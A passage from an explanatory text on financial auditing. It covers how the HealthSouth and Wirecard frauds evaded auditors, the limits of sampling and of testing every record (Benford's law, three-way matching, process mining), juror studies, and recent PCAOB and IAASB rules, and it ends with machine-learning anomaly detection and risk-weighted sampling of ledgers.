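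Michael Vines, who had worked in the department that kept the asset records, testified to a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2003. He said his supervisor had told him to take expenses between $500 and just under $5,000 out of the expense accounts and record them as assets. When a congressman asked why the auditors, Ernst & Young, had not noticed, Vines replied that they paid no attention to items below $5,000.

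The evidence for the $5,000 threshold therefore comes from an employee who dealt with the auditors only through his supervisor. But he had carried out the instructions he described, and they make little sense unless someone at the company believed the threshold existed. Vines also agreed with the congressman that more than $1 billion had moved from expenses to assets. Moving that much in items below $5,000 would take over 200,000 entries, or about 110 for each of the company's 1,800 facilities. This is possible over several years, though some of the false assets were probably larger single entries.

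An auditor who examines only items above a threshold will never find a false entry below it. Monetary unit sampling can select entries of any size. Suppose the auditor selects one dollar in every million, and somebody has recorded $4,000 repairs as equipment. Each repair has a 0.4% chance of selection. If there are 250 of them, totaling $1 million, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 63%. With 750 of them, totaling $3 million, it is 95%.

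The auditor must then recognise a false entry in the sample. This should be easy for a repair recorded as equipment, since the invoice shows what the company bought. It may be harder for an asset that never existed. Vines said that when the auditors asked about an item during the 2001 audit, his supervisor searched the payments system for an invoice of about the right amount, scanned it, altered it on her computer and gave it to them. He had earlier testified in court about an asset in Kansas supported by an altered document for one in Massachusetts. Someone would have had to go to Kansas to check whether the asset existed.

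Searching every record would have caught the moved expenses, because a query can list all transfers from expense accounts to asset accounts. Diana Henze, a vice president of finance at the company, did run queries of this kind. She had noticed that after her superiors asked her to reopen the books at the end of each quarter, earnings always jumped to the figure that Wall Street expected. In late 1999 she complained to the compliance department and explained how to search for the suspicious entries.

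Kelly Cullison, the compliance director, ran the searches and found entries for large amounts. She had no access to the documents behind them, so she could not tell whether they were legitimate. She passed the complaint to her superior, who later told her that he had looked into it and closed the case. The fraud continued for more than three years.

HealthSouth's internal auditors could not have followed it up either. By 1999 there were about ten of them, and they planned to visit about 100 of the company's 1,800 facilities a year. The managers made many of their false entries at headquarters after the facilities had sent in their figures, so visits to the facilities would not have revealed those entries. The head of internal audit had no access to the headquarters books.

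After leaving HealthSouth, Vines contacted Ernst & Young with his allegations. Accounting Today's *E&Y Files Suit Against HealthSouth* reports the firm's claim that HealthSouth executives had faked documents to deceive it. HealthSouth blamed the firm for failing to detect the fraud but lost in Alabama's supreme court, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Court Rules Against HealthSouth In Auditor Dispute* (2014).

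### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, announced in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The sum was about a quarter of its balance sheet. It was supposed to be in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the account documents were false. The company filed for insolvency within days. EY, formerly Ernst & Young, had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about ten years.

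The missing money was in a handful of accounts, each far above any threshold, and an auditor would normally ask for confirmation of every one, so sample size had nothing to do with this failure. Testing every ledger entry by computer would not have helped much, since the ledger and the false statements could agree to the cent.

The outcome depended on who answered the auditor's question. For some years EY relied on confirmations from the trustee who supposedly looked after Wirecard's money, rather than getting them directly from the banks. Like the rented office in Chicago, the trustee was answering in place of a bank. When EY pressed for evidence from the banks themselves in 2020, the fraud collapsed within weeks.

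The Financial Times had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and in 2019 it reported allegations from inside the company. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against the shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's supervisory board then hired another accounting firm, KPMG, which reported in April 2020 that it could not obtain enough evidence that the money existed.

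### Five ways to miss a fraud

These audits failed for five main reasons, and most of the frauds involved more than one. The table shows what extra testing could have done about each reason.

| Cause | Example | Would a larger sample have helped? | Would a test of every record have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable selection | HealthSouth's items below $5,000 | Only if small items had a chance of selection | Yes |
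| Records missing from the sampling frame | WorldCom's entries without authorized projects | Not from the same list | Yes, with the whole ledger |
| Forged evidence | Equity Funding's policy files, Wirecard's bank documents | No | Only if the forgers left contradictions in the records |
| Denied access | WorldCom's general ledger | No | Nobody could have run it |
| Warnings not pursued | HealthSouth's complaint of 1999 | No | No, since a search had already found the entries |

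In all of these cases, changing how the auditors chose items would have helped more than enlarging their samples, which would have made little difference. Random selection from a complete list addresses both predictable selection and missing records, and a modest sample chosen this way would probably have been enough to detect the frauds at WorldCom and HealthSouth.

Testing every record has an advantage over sampling when the false records contradict one another, as the two subsidiaries' books did at Equity Funding. A sampled policy might have a perfect file, but nobody had forged a matching loan in the other subsidiary's books for every policy. Forgers can produce a few dozen documents on request far more easily than keep hundreds of thousands of records consistent.

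If the evidence that contradicts a company's records lies outside them, auditors won't find it by searching the records, however thoroughly. The committee on Equity Funding said that a detailed audit, in which the auditor examines many more transactions than usual, is more likely to detect fraud. But it said such an audit may still miss forgery, collusion and unrecorded transactions, because the auditor has to stop asking questions at some point. An auditor can check a signature on a confirmation, then the authority of the person who signed it, then the authority of whoever vouched for that person, gaining some confidence at each step but never certainty.

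This is a fair argument against expecting perfection, but it is a weaker excuse than it seems, because in three of these four cases a readily available check would have exposed the fraud: a full loan number, a look at the ledger, or a letter to the right bank.

Denied access differs from the other causes, such as good forgeries, because the auditor always knows when a manager has refused to hand over the ledger. The auditor can tell the audit committee or refuse to give an opinion, but commercial interests discourage both. Andersen called WorldCom a "Crown jewel" among its clients. From 1999 to 2001, Andersen earned $7.8 million from auditing the company's main accounts and about $50 million from consulting, tax and litigation work.

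### What enforcement cases and surveys add

Four cases are too few to show which causes are common. In a 2001 article on the ten most frequent audit deficiencies, Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson examined 45 cases from 1987 to 1997 in which the SEC had penalized auditors over fraudulent accounts. The SEC faulted the auditors for gathering too little evidence in 80% of the cases, lacking professional care in 71%, and showing too little scepticism in 60%. In 40% they had relied too much on asking managers questions, and in 29% they had failed to confirm customers' debts properly.

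"Too little evidence" can mean that an auditor tested too small a sample or that the auditor accepted a manager's explanation without a document. The categories overlap, and the SEC wrote its findings after it knew how each fraud had turned out. The findings are better evidence of what regulators blame auditors for than of what would have prevented the frauds.

The profession's own advice after Equity Funding placed little emphasis on sample size. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which included the sampling specialist Stringer, published its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* in 1978. None of the report's eight headings on detecting fraud mentions sampling. They include investigating clients, acting at once on serious doubts about managers' honesty, and learning how earlier frauds had worked.

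Surveys of fraud investigators show how frauds first come to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, collected 1,921 cases for its 2024 report:

| How the fraud was first detected | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 14% |
| Management review | 13% |
| External audit | 3% |

Most of the cases in the survey were thefts by employees, and the median loss was $145,000. Zotefoams's auditor set its materiality at £1,023,000, so its audit was not designed to find a loss that small. Only about 5% of the cases involved false financial statements. The 3% is therefore weaker evidence that external auditors hardly ever find fraud than people often assume. The survey does suggest that employees notice a great deal that tests of the records miss, and the larger frauds fit this pattern. Insiders spoke up at Equity Funding,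 HealthSouth and Wirecard, and WorldCom's British staff told the auditors about an unsupported entry twenty months before the company admitted anything.

### The frauds that nobody found

This evidence comes only from frauds that somebody eventually discovered. It also leaves out most of the frauds that auditors stopped early, because a company that corrects its accounts before publishing them does not cause a scandal.

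This makes it impossible to judge from famous cases how good auditors are. Suppose that in one country managers attempt 100 large frauds, auditors stop 80 of them, and half of the remaining 20 end in public collapse. In another country, managers attempt 20, auditors stop none, and half end in public collapse. Both countries have ten scandals in which auditors missed the fraud, even though auditors in the first country are far better at stopping it.

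In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are ever detected. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, and investors, journalists and regulators scrutinized them unusually closely. The economists compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others. Their estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed nearly all their frauds. If it missed some, the true share detected in normal times is lower.

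The undiscovered frauds probably also differ in kind from the known ones. An entry for exactly $560,000,000 is easy to find once somebody looks, and a scheme that must more than double in size to pay its bills will run out of money. Investigators might never find a fraud that consists of small entries, is supported by good forgeries and does not need to grow. Predictable selection and forged evidence may therefore account for more missed frauds than the known cases suggest.

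## Testing every transaction, from 2002

In October 2002, a few months after WorldCom admitted its fraud, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99, or SAS 99. It required auditors to look for fraud in the journal entries of every company they audited. The current version for companies listed in the United States is the PCAOB's *AS 2401*.

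The requirement exists because the managers who run a company's controls can also override them. Under the 2002 wording, which the PCAOB keeps on its website, auditors must select and test specific journal entries even if the controls over them work well. They must also ask the people who prepare the accounts about inappropriate or unusual entries. According to the PCAOB, the rule extends to changes that never pass through the ledger, such as those head office makes directly to the draft statements when it combines the figures of several subsidiaries.

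SAS 99 described what fraudulent entries often look like and said that auditors might need software to find them. It did not tell auditors to test every entry, but a program can find the unusual entries in a ledger only by going through all of them, so auditors who followed this advice were soon running tests on whole ledgers, which is called full-population testing. The table lists queries that the garden-tools wholesaler's auditor might run to check for some of the warning signs in SAS 99. The cut-offs are invented because the standard gives none.

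| Warning sign in SAS 99 | Possible query |
| --- | --- |
| A seldom-used account | Entries to accounts with fewer than five entries in the year |
| A person who does not normally make entries | Everything posted by users with fewer than ten entries |
| A late entry with little or no explanation | Entries made after the year-end close with an empty description |
| Round numbers or a consistent ending | Amounts divisible by $10,000, or ending in 999 |

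WorldCom's entry for exactly $560,000,000 would have appeared on the last list. But the warning signs are public, so a manager who knows them can instead enter $559,812,340 in the middle of a quarter, with a plausible description.

### From the ledger to the exceptions

Suppose the wholesaler's ledger has 240,000 lines for the year. The auditor asks for all of them, including any that staff typed in during January but dated December. Each line should show its entry number, account, amount, date, description, user name and the time it was entered. It is safest for the auditor to run the extraction or watch it, because whoever prepares the file can leave things out, as Equity Funding's staff did with the loan numbers.

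The auditor then has to prove that the extract is complete. The usual way is to rebuild the closing balance of each account:

opening balance + debits − credits = closing balance

If receivables started the year at $9,400,000, and the extract contains debits of $61,200,000 and credits of $60,598,800, the closing balance should be $10,001,200. If the accounts show $10,000,000, then $1,200 of credits is probably missing from the extract. An entry and its later reversal could both be missing without changing any balance, so the auditor also looks for gaps in the entry numbers. Passing both checks shows that the auditor has the whole ledger, but some sales may never have been recorded in it.

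Next, the auditor applies rules to the transactions, and some of these rules are enough to establish an error. If the auditor multiplies quantity by price on every invoice and compares the result with the recorded amount, each mismatch is an error, and there is no sampling risk because every invoice was checked. Most of the SAS 99 warning signs, however, only give the auditor a reason to look further.

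When a test flags a record, auditors call it an exception and have to follow it up, much as Dicksee's clerks followed up an entry without a tick. The auditor looks at the supporting documents, talks to whoever made the entry, and decides whether it is proper, a breach of a control or a misstatement. If the entry is fraudulent, the auditor can quickly search the ledger for others by the same user or with the same wording, which could take weeks on paper.

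### Benford's law

Some tests use nothing but the amounts. In many collections of numbers, far more begin with a 1 than with a 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881 from the wear on books of logarithms, and the physicist Frank Benford checked it on about 20,000 numbers in 1938. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Growth gives some idea of why. A sum that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from $1,000 to $2,000, but only about one year to get from $9,000 to $10,000, so it spends much more time with a 1 in front. For 10,000 payments, the law predicts these first digits:

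| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected payments | 3,010 | 1,761 | 1,249 | 969 | 792 | 669 | 580 | 512 | 458 |

Suppose the wholesaler requires a manager's approval for payments of $5,000 or more, and a purchasing clerk submits false invoices for amounts between $4,000 and $4,999. The auditor finds 1,100 payments that begin with a 4, 131 more than expected. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30 (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.0969 × 0.9031)), so an excess of 131 needs an explanation. HealthSouth's entries just below $5,000 might have produced a similar excess.

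The test can't identify which of the 1,100 payments are false, and most of them should be genuine. It also misses small frauds. Twenty false invoices would raise the count by about 20, well within normal chance variation.

With more data, a test of first digits against Benford's law becomes sensitive to differences that don't matter. If 10 million payments follow the law except for 5,000 standard delivery fees of $45, the number of payments beginning with a 4 will be almost five standard deviations too high, although nothing is wrong. Many sets of numbers have no reason to follow the law, such as invoice numbers, or sales at a shop that charges a few fixed prices for most of its goods. An unusual pattern of digits is a reason to look at a group of payments more closely, but not finding one is very weak evidence that they are all genuine.

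### Matching orders, receipts and invoices

Before a company pays a supplier, it can compare the purchase order, the record of goods received and the supplier's invoice. Accountants call this a three-way match. An auditor with all three files can repeat it for every purchase of the year. Here are four invented purchases of hedge trimmers at an agreed price of $80:

| Ordered | Received | Invoiced | Result |
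| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 at $80 | 100 | 100 at $80 | Match |
| 100 at $80 | 90 | 100 at $80 | $800 too much, for ten missing trimmers |
| 50 at $80 | 50 | 50 at $88 | $400 too much, because of the price |
| No order | None | $4,000 | Nothing supports the invoice |

A three-way match is more informative than a search for round numbers because it compares documents that different people should have prepared. But a mismatch can have an innocent cause. The ten missing trimmers may have arrived a week later, or the warehouse may have counted boxes while the supplier counted trimmers. Companies therefore usually allow small differences. With a tolerance of 2%, a supplier could overcharge by $160 on each of a thousand $8,000 invoices, or $160,000 in total, without causing an exception.

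A match also does not prove that a purchase was genuine, since McKesson & Robbins had matching papers for drugs that did not exist. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi describe a subtler scheme in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*. An employee waits until a manager has approved an order, raises its value by too little to require a new approval, and takes a kickback from the supplier. If the supplier invoices the new amount, the order, receipt and invoice all agree. To discover the scheme, the auditor has to know the order's original value.

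### Process mining

Accounting systems often keep event logs, which record who did what and when. Process mining uses these logs to reconstruct the path each transaction took through the company. CAAF's *Process Mining* (2021), a guide for public-sector auditors in Canada, lists the minimum data: a number that identifies the case, the activity, and the time. Auditors also need the user's name to check whether different people handled different steps.

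Jans and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invoice. The finished document gives a date of 10 February, a value of $120 and John's signature. According to the log, this is how it got there:

| Time on 12 February | User | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:23 | Mike | Enters the invoice for $100 and dates it 10 February |
| 8:43 | John | Changes $100 to $120 |
| 8:44 | John | Signs the invoice |

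John approved an amount he had changed himself a minute earlier. An auditor who looked only at the finished invoice would see a correct-looking amount and a valid signature.

To mine a whole purchasing process, the auditor first chooses what counts as one case, such as an invoice, an order or a single line of an order. Software then sorts the events of each case by time and counts how many cases followed each path. The auditor can examine the rare paths, or write a rule ("the person who approves an order must not also record the delivery") and check every case against it.

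Jans and colleagues tried this on purchasing data from a European financial services company. Of 10,000 order lines, 3,066 followed the same path: somebody created the order, it was signed and released, the invoice came in, and the company paid. Eight paths covered 91% of the lines, and the other 900 or so followed less common paths.

The most common path does not include a recorded delivery. Employees at this company could switch off the requirement to record one, which makes sense for services but could also help someone hide payments for goods that never arrived. A strict three-way match would have flagged nearly a third of the order lines just for lacking a delivery record.

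Other checks found that every payment followed an invoice with the same reference number, and that no one had both signed and released the same order. In 21 cases, however, the person who released the order had also recorded the delivery, which the system did not prevent. If those cases were among the 10,000 order lines, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one.

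In 2014 the same three researchers published a field study that compared process mining with an ordinary internal audit. They used purchasing data that a leading global bank's internal auditors had already examined with conventional methods. Process mining revealed problems the auditors had not found: payments without approval, cases in which one person had done two jobs that should have been separate, and breaches of the bank's own procedures.

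This is good evidence that process mining can find breaches that an ordinary audit misses, because both groups worked on the same data. It is weaker evidence about which method is better overall. The researchers advocated process mining and were looking for the kind of problem it is good at finding. The study covers only one bank, and a missing approval does not mean the payment was wrong. The researchers recommended process mining as a complement to existing methods. The Canadian guide goes further and refers to "replacing sampling and providing increased audit assurance". That is reasonable for facts the log records, such as who approved what, but a log doesn't show whether the goods were worth their price.

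Process mining also depends on a complete and unaltered log. Companies sometimes switch off part of the logging to save computing power, and Jans and colleagues explicitly do not consider the possibility that somebody alters the log. They compare the log to a surveillance camera and argue that employees who know about it will be less inclined to steal. This is plausible for a clerk but less so for an administrator who can turn off the logging.

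### A hundred false entries in ten million

Suppose a ledger has 10 million entries, of which 100 are false. A test flags 90% of the false entries and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False entries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine entries | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one exception in 1,100 is a false entry. If an auditor needs 15 minutes for each, following up all of them will take about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. The general formula is

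share of exceptions that are false entries = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of false entries in the ledger, s the share of those that the test flags, and f the share of genuine entries that it flags by mistake. When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. A perfect s of 100% would add only ten false entries to the list. For half the exceptions to be false entries, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

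One way to lower f is to require an entry to fail two tests. If both tests have the rates above and their errors are unrelated, 81 false entries and about 1,000 genuine ones will fail both, so one exception in 13 will be a false entry. But the errors are usually related. Accountants make many legitimate year-end adjustments by hand, in round numbers, and such entries fail several tests together. If half the genuine entries that fail one test also fail the other, there will be about 50,000 false alarms. Requiring two failures also lets a fraudster stay off the list by passing just one of the tests.

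### What auditors do with the exceptions

Auditors can often clear many exceptions together. If 60,000 of them come from a program that posts the previous week's sales every Sunday, the auditor can test the program instead of checking each entry. The auditor could then miss a false entry that somebody has hidden among the Sunday postings.

Auditors can also rank the exceptions, for instance by amount or by how many rules they break, and start at the top. If the top 1,000 contain 60 of the 90 flagged false entries, the auditor will find two thirds of them with 1% of the work. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* proposes that auditors classify some exceptions themselves and let software learn from those decisions how to classify the rest. Learned anomaly detectors, which auditors began trying in the late 2010s, can rank every entry in the ledger.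 However good the ranking is, the auditor has to stop somewhere without knowing how many false entries remain.

Some auditors sample the exceptions. Handler and Preslmayr (2023) describe an audit by the City of Vienna in which the auditors ran all 2,550 cases through process-mining software and then sampled the irregular ones. The account appears in *Case Study*, a series on the website of a company that sells the software.

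An auditor can use a random sample to draw a conclusion about all the exceptions. But a sample of 100 from the 100,089 exceptions has only about a 9% chance of including any of the 90 false entries. If all 100 turn out to be genuine, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the exceptions are false, which allows for about 3,000 false entries.

The sample supports no conclusion about the 9,899,911 entries that the test did not flag, because none of them could have been selected. Likewise, a sample drawn from the ledger supports no conclusion about sales that were never recorded. An auditor who knew that the test flags 90% of false entries could estimate that it had missed about ten, but nobody knows this rate for real frauds, because it depends on the ones that were never found.

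To estimate how many of the unflagged entries are false, the auditor has to sample them separately. A random sample of 299 with no errors would show that fewer than 1% are false, or fewer than about 99,000. To bring that limit down to 100 entries, the auditor would need to check nearly 300,000. It is more practical to set an upper limit on the amount of money misstated, by drawing a monetary unit sample from the unflagged entries. So an auditor who has tested every record by computer may still need Stringer's method.

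False alarms may also make auditors less careful. In an experiment, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues found that auditors responded less sceptically to warnings from data analytics when earlier warnings had often been false. Consistently rewarding scepticism, whether or not it uncovered a misstatement, made them more sceptical. After a thousand harmless exceptions, an auditor may accept a poor explanation for the next one. If that happens with half of the false entries flagged, the test with a 90% detection rate will in effect find only 45 out of 100.

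### How much auditors use these tests

Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics*, studied five international accounting firms in Norway. They interviewed the head of professional practice at each firm, surveyed 216 partners and managers, and asked about the tools used on 109 audits. Auditors made limited use of data analytics and rarely used the more advanced kinds. The five heads had different strategies for introducing the tools and were very unsure how inspectors would react to them.

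Auditors in one small country reported these figures themselves, before 2020, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the tools are today. But staff at a firm investing in a new technology have little reason to understate their use of it, so the low figures are believable for their time.

Austin, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *The Data Analytics Journey*, interviewed people on several sides of the audit. They found growing tension between company managers and audit partners over fees. Managers and auditors were also confused and frustrated because accounting rules did not deal specifically with data analytics. Auditors said they deliberately used analytics to offer clients insights into their business. Regulators worried that this could reduce auditors' independence and audit quality. The worry is reasonable, since an auditor who runs a query to show a client which products sell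 best is spending time on work that does not test whether the sales happened.

In *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation*, a review of the research, Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022) conclude that accounting firms tend to follow their clients in adopting technology. Auditing standards did not forbid analytics, but they contained so little guidance on it that firms feared trouble with regulators if they used it. Firms also feared that using it would make them easier to sue.

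### Whether jurors blame auditors more

The fear of lawsuits is partly reasonable, because testing every entry can take away a defense. An auditor who samples 1% of the entries and misses a false one can say it was not in the sample. If the auditor tested them all, the false entry may have been on a list of exceptions that the auditor never read.

*Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023) summarizes an experiment with people acting as jurors, which varied how the auditors had tested the accounts and what they had said about the company's internal controls. When the auditors had approved the controls, jurors found them more negligent if they had used traditional statistical sampling than if they had used advanced data analytics. Jurors saw testing every transaction as a sign of a better audit. When the auditors had warned that the controls were bad, jurors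 blamed them less and the investors who were suing more, whichever method the auditors had used.

Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors saw more negligence when artificial intelligence, rather than members of the audit team, had picked the exceptions for follow-up. They link this to a general distrust of algorithms.

*Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence* reports four experiments, the first of which varied the size of the auditor's sample. A larger sample made jurors less likely to find the auditor negligent, but it also raised the standard of care they expected, which partly offset this effect. If most firms start testing whole populations, jurors may therefore come to expect it, and the advantage it gives an individual auditor today could shrink.

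Participants in Gilbertson and Herron's experiment wanted 17% of items examined. A full-population test covers far more than that if every item a computer reads counts as examined. But a lawyer for the investors would presumably point out that if people looked into only 1,000 exceptions out of 10 million entries, they examined just 0.01%. On the whole, the experiments suggest that full testing does not in itself increase an auditor's liability, but they involve invented cases, and real trials have lawyers and expert witnesses on both sides.

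### Rules for technology-assisted analysis

In June 2024, the American audit regulator, the PCAOB (2024), addressed the uncertainty by amending its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risks. The changes concern "technology-assisted analysis", its term for using software to analyse electronic information. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* gives examples, such as recalculating a company's figures, comparing them with information from third parties, and examining how different types of transactions are related. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Certain Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* explains that auditors had asked how the existing standards applied to such work, and that the regulator had found some auditors breaking those standards.

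The amendments affect several of the steps described above:

- When auditors use criteria to flag items for investigation, they have to consider whether those items point to misstatements or to weak controls.
- If auditors use one analysis for two purposes, such as assessing risk and testing amounts, they have to design it to serve both.
- Auditors need data that are detailed enough for the question. Monthly purchase totals, for example, are no evidence that each purchase had a receipt.
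- Controls over the company's information technology get more emphasis, since a test is only as good as the data that the system supplies.
- If a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, such as a bank, auditors have to evaluate whether it is reliable.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents American auditors of listed companies, was most concerned about the last of these. In its *Comment Letter to the SEC re Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* (2024), the CAQ objected that the final requirement differed significantly from what came before. Some requirement of this kind seems sensible after Equity Funding and Wirecard, where information that supposedly came from banks was false.

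The SEC (2024) asked for public comments in July and later approved the amendments. According to the Federal Register, they apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If a company's fiscal year starts in January, the first audit under the new rules covers its 2026 accounts, and the auditor will usually finish it in early 2027. The rules do not require auditors to use analytics or test whole populations, and they set no minimum share of exceptions to investigate.

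The international standards are about two years behind. In August 2026 the IAASB, the board that writes them, published drafts of three revised standards: ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment, puts more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure, and clarifies how the requirements apply when auditors use technology to obtain and evaluate evidence. The IAASB is accepting comments until 15 December 2026.

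In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the final versions in the last quarter of 2027, so auditors who follow the international standards will work under the old ones for some time. It is also revising ISA 501, which covers attendance at stock counts, and ISA 505, which covers letters to customers and banks. It hopes to finish those two in early 2028.

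## Machine learning and AI agents in auditing, from the late 2010s

A query for round numbers or late entries finds only the kind of entry its writer had in mind. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017), Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues from a German AI institute and the accounting firm PwC tried to overcome this limit by having a program learn from the ledger what normal entries look like. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each entry and then tries to rebuild it. Auditors then check the entries that it rebuilds badly.

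### How an autoencoder flags an entry

A neural network works with numbers, so the researchers turned every ledger line into a row of zeros and ones, with one column for each value that a field can take. Six fields in one company's ledger became 401 columns. The first half of the network reduces those 401 numbers to three, and the second half rebuilds all 401 from the three. Training adjusts the network over many passes through the ledger to make the rebuilt lines as close as possible to the originals. Three numbers cannot hold every detail, so the network learns to rebuild the patterns that most lines share but rebuilds lines that break those patterns poorly.

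Suppose that at the garden-tools wholesaler, sales invoices always go to the receivables account and payroll runs always go to the wages account. Somebody then posts a sales invoice to wages. The network might rebuild the line as if it followed the usual pattern:

| | Sales invoice | Payroll run | Receivables | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rebuilt line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

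The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the two rows:

E = (1/k) × Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², summed from j = 1 to k

Here k is the number of columns, xⱼ is the actual value in column j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt one. The rebuilt values are wrong in two of the four columns, so E is 0.5. For an ordinary invoice, E would be close to zero.

A search for rarely used accounts would miss this line, because sales invoices and the wages account are both common and only their combination is rare. Schreyer and colleagues consider rare combinations more serious than rare single values, since people committing fraud try to imitate regular activity. The auditors they consulted associated rare single values more with error.

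To test the method, they planted 95 artificial anomalies among the 307,457 lines of one real ledger and 100 among the 172,990 lines of another. They kept only the networks that caught every planted line and compared how many lines each one flagged. On the first ledger, the simplest network flagged 19,233 lines, while the deepest flagged only 482, about one in five of which was planted. On the second ledger, the deepest network flagged 1,080 lines, about one in eleven of which was planted. The other flagged lines included postings to the wrong account, entries without a currency, and rental payments that differed slightly from the usual ones.

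An auditor could not expect results this good, because the researchers knew which lines they had planted and could reject any network that missed one. The planted lines were also as easy as possible to spot, since they contained values or combinations that occurred nowhere else in the ledger.

The method also assumes that fraud departs from normal practice. But a sales manager can invent a $1,200 sale to a real shop and have the usual clerk enter it on a weekday afternoon. The entry then looks like thousands of genuine ones, so the network rebuilds it accurately. Frequent fraud can also escape detection, because the network trains on the ledger it is checking. HealthSouth's entries below $5,000 may have been common enough for a network to learn them as normal.

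### A hundred flagged entries of one kind

Gronewald and colleagues planted five kinds of anomaly in each of their four client ledgers: extreme amounts, extreme payment periods, unusual pairs of accounts, never-used debit accounts, and never-used credit accounts. They then ran nine detectors that learn without being told which entries are false. They examined the top 100 entries in the rankings because auditors can follow up only the highest-ranked entries.

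On the largest ledger, an autoencoder and two related methods each ranked an average of 98 planted anomalies among their top 100 postings. But at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to an account that nobody had used before. A detector that measures how far each posting is from its nearest neighbours found only 34 planted anomalies, but they were more varied.

To reward variety, the researchers gave each kind of anomaly a fair share of the list, here 20 of the 100 places, and gave no credit for further hits of that kind:

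score = (1/5) × Σ min(hits of kind t, 20) / 20, summed over the five kinds

A list with 96 anomalies of one kind and two of another scores (1 + 0.1)/5, or 0.22. The nearest-neighbour detector scored between 0.28 and 0.34 with about a third as many hits. Giving each kind an equal share of the score is a convention, and an auditor worried mainly about new accounts could reasonably prefer the first list.

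How the researchers encoded the data explains much of the pattern. Each account on the main side of an entry had its own column, so a never-used account stood out. Rare accounts on the other side had no column of their own, and every detector missed nearly all the never-used accounts on that side.

On an artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, five of the nine detectors each gave at least 96 of their top 100 anomaly rankings to legitimate entries on rarely used accounts such as wages, rent and utilities. The hardest anomalies to find were 20 entries that each cleared an earlier invoice for a different amount. Even a model trained on the correct answers ranked none of them in its top 1,000, because it processed one line at a time. A simple comparison of each clearing entry with its invoice put all 20 in the top 1,000.

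Rules and detectors also worked well together. One rule picked out entries made at the weekend or outside working hours, and 2.5% of those entries were anomalous. Among the 100 of them that the best detector ranked highest, 23% were anomalous.

Feedback from auditors helped a model find more anomalies, but mostly of the kinds already found. A simulated auditor checked 25 entries at a time and marked the anomalous ones, and the model then used these labels to rank the remaining entries again. After 100 checks on the artificial ledger, the auditor had found 68 anomalies on average, compared with 40 without feedback. These covered an average of only 3.0 of the eight kinds in the ledger, up from 2.7. In one run, 60 of the 71 anomalies found were of a single kind.

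### Letting a model's score guide the sample

An auditor can't project results from the top of a ranked list to the rest of the ledger. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a way to use a model's predictions and still draw a valid conclusion about the whole ledger. They borrowed the idea of a risk-limiting audit from election auditing. PwC funded the work.

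The auditor draws items at random, but gives those that the model considers suspicious a higher chance of selection. On its own this would distort the result, so the auditor corrects each finding for the chance the item had. If item i makes up a share πᵢ of the total recorded amount, has a taint of fᵢ (the part of its recorded amount that is wrong), and had a chance qᵢ of being the next item drawn, it counts as

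Z = fᵢ × πᵢ / qᵢ

Suppose a model marks $1 million of the wholesaler's $10 million of receivables as high-risk, and the auditor takes half the sample from that $1 million and half from the rest. Within each group, the auditor selects dollars at random, as in monetary unit sampling. The true misstatement is 20% of the high-risk dollars and 0.5% of the others, or $245,000 in all.

| | Share of the dollars | Share of the sample | Correction | Average taint | Average after correction |
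| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 20% | 4% |
| Others | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The uncorrected average over the whole sample would be 10.25%, which projects to a misstatement of more than $1 million. The corrected average is 2.45%, which projects to $245,000, the actual misstatement.

If the model is wrong and most of the misstatement is among the other dollars, the corrected estimate is still right on average, as long as every item had some chance of selection. But the estimate varies more from sample to sample, so the auditor has to examine more items.

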